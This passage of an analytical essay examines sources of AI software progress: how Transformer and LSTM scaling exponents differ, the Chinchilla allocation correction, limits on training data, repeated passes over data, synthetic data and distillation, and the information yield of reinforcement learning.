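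The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7. Either way, small improvements of this kind can't explain a factor of thousands.

### Two power laws with different exponents

The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

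They described each design by a power law, L − 1.9 = A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore raised the exponent a lot, while several years of refinements to the Transformer barely changed it.

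A difference in exponents makes the gain grow with compute. Suppose the loss above the floor is A₁/C^α₁ for an old method and A₂/C^α₂ for a new one. If the new method uses compute C, the old one matches it with some other amount C′, where

A₁/C′^α₁ = A₂/C^α₂.

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain rises without limit. For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the power is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. With the published constants (A is 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for this Transformer), the formula gives:

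| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^17 | 4.20 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 3.43 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.71 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) follows Kaplan and colleagues in attributing the Transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Gundlach's models read only 128 tokens at a time, so those experiments may understate the difference. The 2026 paper also observes that improvements by a constant factor are more common than improvements to the exponent. Its best method, which does improve the exponent, reached a 1.55-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

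In an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may also have made capability rise faster with compute. The saving in compute would then depend on scale, but the paper leaves this question to later work.

### The cost of Kaplan's allocation

The second change that Gundlach's team identified is the move from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and text to the Chinchilla split of Hoffmann and colleagues. It has no effect on a model's design, and researchers can calculate the gain without training anything. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct, inserted the number of parameters and tokens that Kaplan's rule prescribes, and solved for the compute that would reach the same loss with the best split. Their closed-form expression gives:

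| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The gain shrinks and then grows as compute increases because the two rules agree at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small below that point and too large above it. At 10^24 FLOP, it gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, whereas the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives about a twelfth as many parameters and twelve times as many tokens.

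This pattern helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake for two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

The exact gain is uncertain because the calculation uses the faulty constants from the 2022 paper. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the published constants give a 3.7-fold gain and the refitted ones about 2.4-fold.

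### Adding up to 3,360

Gundlach's team combined these results for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023. They could not test mixtures of experts, so they used a twofold gain from earlier studies.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
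| Mixture of experts | 2 | Assumed constant |
| Other changes to the Transformer | about 1.3 | Roughly constant |
| Product | 3,360 | |

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300. Because gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives these two changes 88% of the total. A smaller Chinchilla gain would mostly move credit to the Transformer, because the team calculated the factor of 352 by removing the Chinchilla gain from the measured difference between designs.

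The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small inventions could account for the difference, or the 22,000 could be too high. Byrnes considers techniques for handling long texts important, so he was puzzled that the first version explained nearly everything without them. The revision's lower total leaves more room for their contribution.

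The estimated gain also depends heavily on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That figure comes from a trend through many notable models, and GPT-3 had already used over twenty times as much in 2020. With the same algorithms at the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3 405B, the power laws give the Transformer a gain over the LSTM of about 19,000 instead of 1,400.

### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, across a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow larger but are otherwise identical, efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year. Relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain stays at twofold, so the annual improvement is zero. Most of the 63% follows from the exponents. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the gain over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.2^0.33, or 1.6, even though the algorithm is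 unchanged.

Byrnes makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose that Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute. A statistical analysis that assumes a constant gain would find a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch. Byrnes gives the rate as 50% a year, but a tenfold improvement over seven years is about 39% a year.

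The statistical result would be true in one sense, since an LSTM would need ever more compute to keep up. But nobody plans to train a frontier LSTM, so this rate has little bearing on how much next year's methods will improve on this year's. Byrnes guesses informally that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

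The zero in Gundlach's example also depends on the assumption that mixtures of experts give the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain rises with compute. The estimates disagree too much to settle the size of the effect, but if the gain does rise with compute, this series of models would show some progress against dense Transformers too.

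Holding compute fixed removes much of the ambiguity. Using the first version of Gundlach's results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute to a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for most of even the slower rate.

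An algorithm's gain depends on the amount of compute, which weakens the case for multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, part of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach's team ran small experiments, with no model above about 30 million parameters and a final set that took three days on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Their conclusions about 2023 therefore depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude, which Anson Ho calls heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He adds that scale dependence might itself vary with scale. The Transformer's advantage could stop growing, or grow faster, above the range the team tested.

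Small changes in the exponents have large effects at that distance. The team varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% up and down while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing the loss, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this is a poorer test because it also changes the predictions for runs the team had carried out. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

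The exponents could be wrong because of poor tuning. Standard recipes for LSTMs include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When the team removed it from a small LSTM, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, reducing the loss that much takes about eight times the compute. Changing another setting might close some of the remaining gap or change the slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs, so the comparison probably favours the Transformer. However, the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. Their Transformer exponent also agrees with an independent study's 0.092 to 0.106, although Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.154 with different text and a different way of dividing it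 into tokens.

The analysis is also limited to pre-training up to 2023. It includes no experiments on data and leaves out the post-training methods behind recent reasoning models. Epoch AI notes in its essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement, but better data may.

The evidence that some algorithms' gains grow with compute is much stronger than the estimates of how large those gains are. The gap between the two designs widened within the measured range, and the Chinchilla calculation shows a growing gain at large scale with either set of constants. This is enough to reject the assumption that every method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, but not to determine whether the Transformer's gain in 2023 was 100-fold or 10,000-fold.

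### Who gains most

If the result holds, the developers with the most compute benefit most from the same published idea. Under the fitted exponents, a developer with 10,000 times as much compute as a competitor gains about 20 times as much from switching to a Transformer, so its lead in effective compute grows to about 200,000-fold.

The result also changes the likely effect of limits on training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall came from larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer than its designers expected, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Holding algorithms back would be harder if training runs kept growing, because larger runs would make existing methods more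 valuable and new ones easier to notice. These conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble the Transformer, and two past examples are weak evidence for that.

### What small tests miss

When a method's gain depends on compute, testing it at only one small scale can mislead researchers. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail in small tests but would succeed in large ones.

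In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson describes his team's attempt to separate improvements that help at any scale from those that depend on compute. The team added several published techniques to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that they had classed as useful at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports that those they had classed as dependent on compute did nothing or made the model slightly worse.

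One of these was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory was plentiful, and its value became clear only as models grew. But its benefit depends on scale in a different way from the Transformer's, because it relieves a shortage of memory and does not lower the loss for a given number of FLOP. The team also tested only one size of model and relied on earlier papers to classify the inventions, so the experiment can't show how any gain changes with scale.

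However, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments instead of testing at full scale. He also argues that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs. Training models at several sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves would show early whether an algorithm has a better scaling exponent. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have.

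The two main examples differ in how visible they were at small scale. In Gundlach's fits, the Transformer is already 14 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 25 seconds at the speed Meta achieved. A very small test with modern tuning would therefore have revealed the Transformer's promise. The Chinchilla correction was almost invisible between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, so a small test would have missed it.

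### The compute spent on discovery

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used by the training runs in the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the original Transformer ran on a machine with eight chips and took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The Chinchilla study took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP.

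A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers didn't have to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed thousands of chips for a short time. Among the other three quarters, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If that continues, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

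Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. Josephson expects export restrictions to slow the discovery of the most valuable improvements.

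Barnett's figures can't settle this disagreement because he counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach's team attributes most of the gain to two of them. A compute limit at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer experiments but ruled out the Chinchilla study. Researchers under that limit would have lost very little without the Chinchilla result, however, because it matters mainly in larger runs.

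The estimates also leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and most later large-scale tests, so the actual compute used was higher than Barnett's totals. But researchers with less compute might have designed experiments that needed less of it, so his totals don't establish the minimum needed for discovery.

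## Training data: quantity, quality and coverage

Better training data counts towards software progress, and it may have contributed more to it than better algorithms have. A token count doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sorts data shortages into three kinds, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. Data falls short in quantity when a developer needs more of a kind it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles. It falls short in quality when the examples cover the right skill but are poorly done, such as maths solutions that skip steps and contain mistakes. It falls short in coverage when a skill is missing altogether. For example, the web may contain almost nothing on how to operate the machines in a particular factory, and training data may include thousands of finished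 financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage need different remedies. Collecting more web pages adds quantity, while discarding the worst pages raises average quality but reduces quantity. If the data doesn't cover a skill, somebody has to record or construct new material. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The only data variable in the scaling laws is D, the number of tokens, and the fitted constants absorb the effects of everything else about the text.

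### The case that most of the progress is in data

Anson Ho's best guess is that AI models become 10 times more efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a gap. The best case he knows for data as the main cause comes from the researcher Beren Millidge.

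Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is progress in data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now use heavily filtered text and synthetic text written by other models, and much of it targets the tasks that benchmarks test. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

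The argument also rests on comparisons between pairs of models. Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. On this view, newer models do better because their training data prepares them for the benchmarks from the start. Llama 2 may well know more about things the benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

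The comparison doesn't isolate quality, because Qwen3's training set is also much larger, and training on more text takes more compute. Ho has a more general doubt, because some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho and colleagues, for instance, dropped distilled models because much of the compute behind them lies outside the final training run, and still estimated progress at 6-fold a year. If distillation were the main cause, leaving it out should have lowered the estimate a lot. However, developers rarely disclose how much of their training text came from other models, so nobody can exclude distillation completely.

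The effects of data and methods are also hard to separate. Reasoning models are trained with a new method, trial and feedback, but it works only if a model already succeeds some of the time, and better training text helped models reach that point.

A developer saves the compute whether or not Millidge is right, but the argument matters for forecasts because developers can use up the supply of good human text.

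### Old and new recipes on old and new text

The direct test is to train old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute. A small-scale experiment published in September 2026 did this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a model recipe and a text collection, both openly published. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included changes to the architecture, the form of gradient descent and the learning-rate schedule. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which was much larger and far more elaborately filtered.

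They trained models with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, the largest being about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. For each combination, they searched for the best split between parameters and tokens. Because the training text varied, they compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss. They used the scores to calculate compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 versions.

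At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newer model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. If we divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the gains, as Gundlach's team did, data accounts for about two-thirds.

Improvements in recipe and text had largely independent effects on scores. The experimenters trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted each score as an average plus an effect for the recipe and an effect for the text. This additive formula explained 88% of the variance and left 12% for interactions and noise, though each combination had only one run. But the savings in compute did not multiply. Changing both recipe and text saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0-fold from text and 3.7-fold from the recipe would give 44-fold. On these figures,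 a developer who already had the 2025 text would gain only about 1.25-fold from the 2025 recipe.

The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The questions in OLMES are mostly in ordinary English prose, so training on patents probably helped little. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal knowledge. "Quality" in such experiments means usefulness for a particular test, so it is hard to distinguish from coverage.

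The small scale of the experiments probably favours data over model recipes. A small model has little capacity, so junk text displaces something useful, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Many changes to model recipes served to keep large runs stable or fit them into memory, and those benefits don't show up in small runs. The experimenters also tuned little besides the learning rate, which may have held some recipes back. Their result supports Millidge's claim about web text, but they did not test synthetic data or paid expert demonstrations, which are a large part of his case.

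### Why architecture can still explain most of the older gains

Gundlach's team attributed 88% of the gains they could explain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The 2026 experiment could not have detected either change, because GPT-2 is already a Transformer and every recipe used its own best split between parameters and text.

| | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | September 2026 experiment |
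|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Oldest design | LSTM | GPT-2 |
| Measure | Loss | Scores on ten benchmarks |
| Compute | Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Gain from data | Threefold or less, from earlier literature; not in the total | 12.0-fold |

Without those two changes, the studies give roughly similar estimates of the gains from algorithms. Later refinements to the Transformer gave 1.3- to 2.7-fold gains in Gundlach's experiments, depending on the method of comparison, and a 3.7-fold gain in the 2026 experiment.

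They differ much more about data, mainly because better data can raise benchmark scores a lot while barely lowering the loss on ordinary web pages. Gundlach's team left out the threefold figure because they considered it highly uncertain.

Neither result gives the shares at the frontier, where the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM should be larger and the benefit of filtering may well be smaller.

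### The stock of public text

If larger and better text collections drove much of the progress, the amount of text left matters. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. According to Fortune (2024), they did so partly because developers had found ways to get more out of the text they had, including training on it several times.

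The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance, and that training on it repeatedly would make it worth three to five times as much. They therefore estimate an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval, according to Epoch AI, of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

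At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, the largest training sets held roughly 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024 and Qwen3's 36 trillion in 2025 fit this trend, although some of Qwen3's text was synthetic. If the trend continued from Qwen3, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027, close to Epoch AI's median forecast of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would get there about a year sooner. Epoch AI seems not to have revised the forecast since then.

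Other sources of human text would not postpone the limit for long. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and it would violate users' privacy on an enormous scale. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

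Text is already scarce in some areas, including high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs.

### A second pass and a tenth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses its value when a model sees it again. They trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes, and replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

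D′ = U + U*R**(1 − e^(−*R*/*R**))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a fitted constant of about 15. *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect.

With a collection of 100 billion tokens, the number of repeats, *R*, is 0 after one pass, and the effective amount of data, D′, is 100 billion tokens. A second pass raises *R* to 1 and adds 100 × 15 × (1 − e^(−1/15)) = 97 billion to D′, which is 97% of what the same amount of fresh text would add. The tenth pass raises *R* from 8 to 9 and adds 100 × 15 × (e^(−8/15) − e^(−9/15)) = 57 billion, or 57% as much as fresh text.

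| Pass | Value compared with fresh text | Effective data so far (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 97% | 197 |
| 4 | 85% | 372 |
| 10 | 57% | 777 |
| 16 | 38% | 1,048 |
| 40 | 8% | 1,489 |

However many passes the model makes, the total never exceeds 1,600 billion.

The effect on the loss shrinks much faster. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the second pass lowers the loss by 0.043 and the tenth by only 0.003. Most of this decline would happen with fresh data too, since 100 billion fresh tokens in place of the tenth pass would lower the loss by just 0.004.

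The experiments confirm that the first few passes over the data are highly valuable. When a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

The formula also helps to explain why strict filtering suits small training runs. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of text and enough compute to process a trillion tokens. It can make one pass over everything or ten passes over the best tenth, which are equivalent to 777 billion fresh tokens. Filtering is better if the selected text is at least 29% more useful per token. With four times the compute, the developer can make four passes over everything, equivalent to 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, or 40 over the best tenth, equivalent to 1.5 trillion. The selected text then has to be 2.5 times as useful per token to justify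 filtering.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested two ways of filtering training text. Keeping only the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best improved scores on language tasks, but removing documents that shared long passages did not. They recommend filtering mainly for noisy datasets. They also found that Python code could make up half the training text without lowering the scores, which in effect doubles the supply of data.

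### Limited text and ample compute

The formula assumes that extra passes never do harm, but they can. A model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes overfitted.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. With standard methods, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually raised the loss. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and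 averaging their predictions lowered it further.

| Method | Best loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| The same, with half the weight decay, twice the passes and unlimited models to average | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite size. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method does with 3.75 times as much text. By the 6ND rule, training those five models took on the order of 10,000 times as much compute as training one model of the size the Chinchilla ratio recommends on a single pass over the same text. Compute can therefore substitute for data, but only in very large amounts.

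It is also unclear whether the gain holds at frontier scale. The team's fitted curves suggest a roughly constant gain beyond the 1.6 billion tokens they tested, but Qwen3's training set is more than 20,000 times larger. Even the full 5.17-fold gain would cover less than two years of growth in training sets at the historical rate.

The methods may be more useful where good text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged scored 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Much of the improvement came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

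### Synthetic data and distillation

Averaging the predictions of eight models takes eight times as much compute per answer as using one. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation. They had eight models of 300 million parameters each generate new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight models together and 3.57 for the best single model trained only on the original text.

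A student even beat a single teacher of its own size. This is surprising because the teacher's text adds no facts about the world to the original 200 million tokens. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that each model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in a text, so the student learns the teacher's patterns as well as those it would have found itself. It matters that the student also trains on the original text. Villalobos and colleagues warn that text can become increasingly uniform and unrealistic when models train repeatedly on other models' output alone.

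Distillation from a larger model can save far more compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. As is conventional, the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. The smaller model also depends on the information in the larger one. A model that can generate unlimited practice questions about chemistry still can't describe a factory it has no information about.

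The difficulty with synthetic text is choosing what to keep, not producing enough of it. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets. A program can check a proof or run code, so developers can discard the failures and train on the rest. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to check a legal opinion or a history essay.

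Forethought expects the quality of training data to become harder to improve once it reaches the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the standard of the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter for good existing work or pay experts to produce more. After that, someone has to construct examples better than any human has made. Forethought thinks this will slow progress, even if AI systems do the research, but not stop it. A model can spend a long time producing one excellent demonstration, and its successor can learn from it to do the same thing quickly. It is also often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

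## Learning from trial and feedback

When an answer is easier to check than to produce, a developer can train a model on its own attempts, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). The developer supplies problems and a way to score the answers, and the model generates the training text, so compute partly replaces data.

### Attempt, score, update

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a typical procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, each with long working followed by an answer. A program scores each attempt 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

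Training then changes the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The full method also rescales the advantages and limits the size of each change. The model then makes new attempts with the updated parameters, and the process repeats. The score doesn't show which steps led to the result, so training on a right attempt that includes a pointless detour makes the detour more likely too. These accidental effects average out only over many attempts.

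If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In their final recipe, Khatri and colleagues drop these problems from each batch and permanently remove any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time.

The procedure can produce a lot of training text from few problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The model wrote these solutions itself, but people had to supply problems with known answers. This kind of RL needs tasks whose results a program can check, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running tests on code. If the check is flawed, training also rewards wrong solutions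 that pass it.

### Go without human games

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. The original AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played only against itself, with each game scored by the rules of Go. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

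Go suits self-play unusually well. Two equal players each win about half their games, so the result is always uncertain, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner. AlphaGo Zero also searched through many continuations before each move. Its network was trained to predict the moves the search favoured, so it got feedback on every move as well as on the result.

Unlike some Go programs, language models can't start reinforcement learning (RL) from random parameters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that such a model has an enormous number of possible actions and almost never earns a reward. When two Go players move at random, one of them still wins, but random text practically never solves a maths problem. Developers therefore begin RL with a pre-trained model.

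### Bits per attempt

A pass-or-fail score carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a success is a surprise of −log2 *p* bits and a failure is a surprise of −log2(1 − *p*) bits. The average is

H(*p*) = −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*),

and this is the most that one score can convey, however long the attempt.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt (bits) | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same score |
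|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

The philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token of text for most of pre-training. An attempt at a hard maths problem yields at most one bit and takes more than 10,000 tokens, so the yield is less than 0.0001 bits per token. A long software task may take a million tokens, which reduces the yield another hundredfold.

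The total information from a whole run is small. The 1.6 million attempts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment carried at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, pre-training gets that much from 550,000 tokens, the length of a few novels.

The comparison overstates pre-training's advantage, because most of those 3 bits are details that nobody could predict. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.8 bits per token, and even a perfect model could remove only 0.2 bits of that. With 0.2 bits instead of 3, pre-training is still ahead by a factor of about 2,000 for attempts of 10,000 tokens, and 200,000 for attempts of a million.

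### Why a few bits can be enough

RL nevertheless works quickly. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), it often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and even ten steps can bring strong gains. The essay's explanation is that RL's bits are more valuable because they are all about whether the model succeeded, whereas pre-training uses its bits to predict every token, including the wording of passages that have nothing to do with the task.

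As evidence, the essay compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides feedback on every token but works less well. The essay is explicitly speculative and gives no measurements. The comparison is also confounded, because RL also uses the failed attempts, which imitation discards.

Learning from failures may be valuable in itself. Published text mostly contains other people's finished work and rarely includes the particular mistakes a given model makes halfway through a proof. RL makes those mistakes less likely. Cheng and colleagues also cite research that identifies training on the model's own output as a major reason RL damages other abilities less than imitating examples does.

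However, a small number of bits can only specify a small change, so RL can sharpen a skill the model nearly has but can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the target tasks, until it succeeds at those tasks often enough for RL to begin.

Ord accepts that the bits differ in value, but he expects RL to produce less general models because it mainly improves the skills that developers choose, whereas pre-training improved thousands that nobody had targeted. The results of Cheng and colleagues partly support him. RL on maths problems made both a Qwen model and a Gemma model better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse.

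Developers can also get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Distillation provides much more information because the student model gets feedback on every token of a teacher's solution, but it requires a teacher that can already do the task.

### How performance grows with RL compute

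Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how the success rate on unseen maths problems, *R*, grows with RL compute, *C*. They fitted the curve

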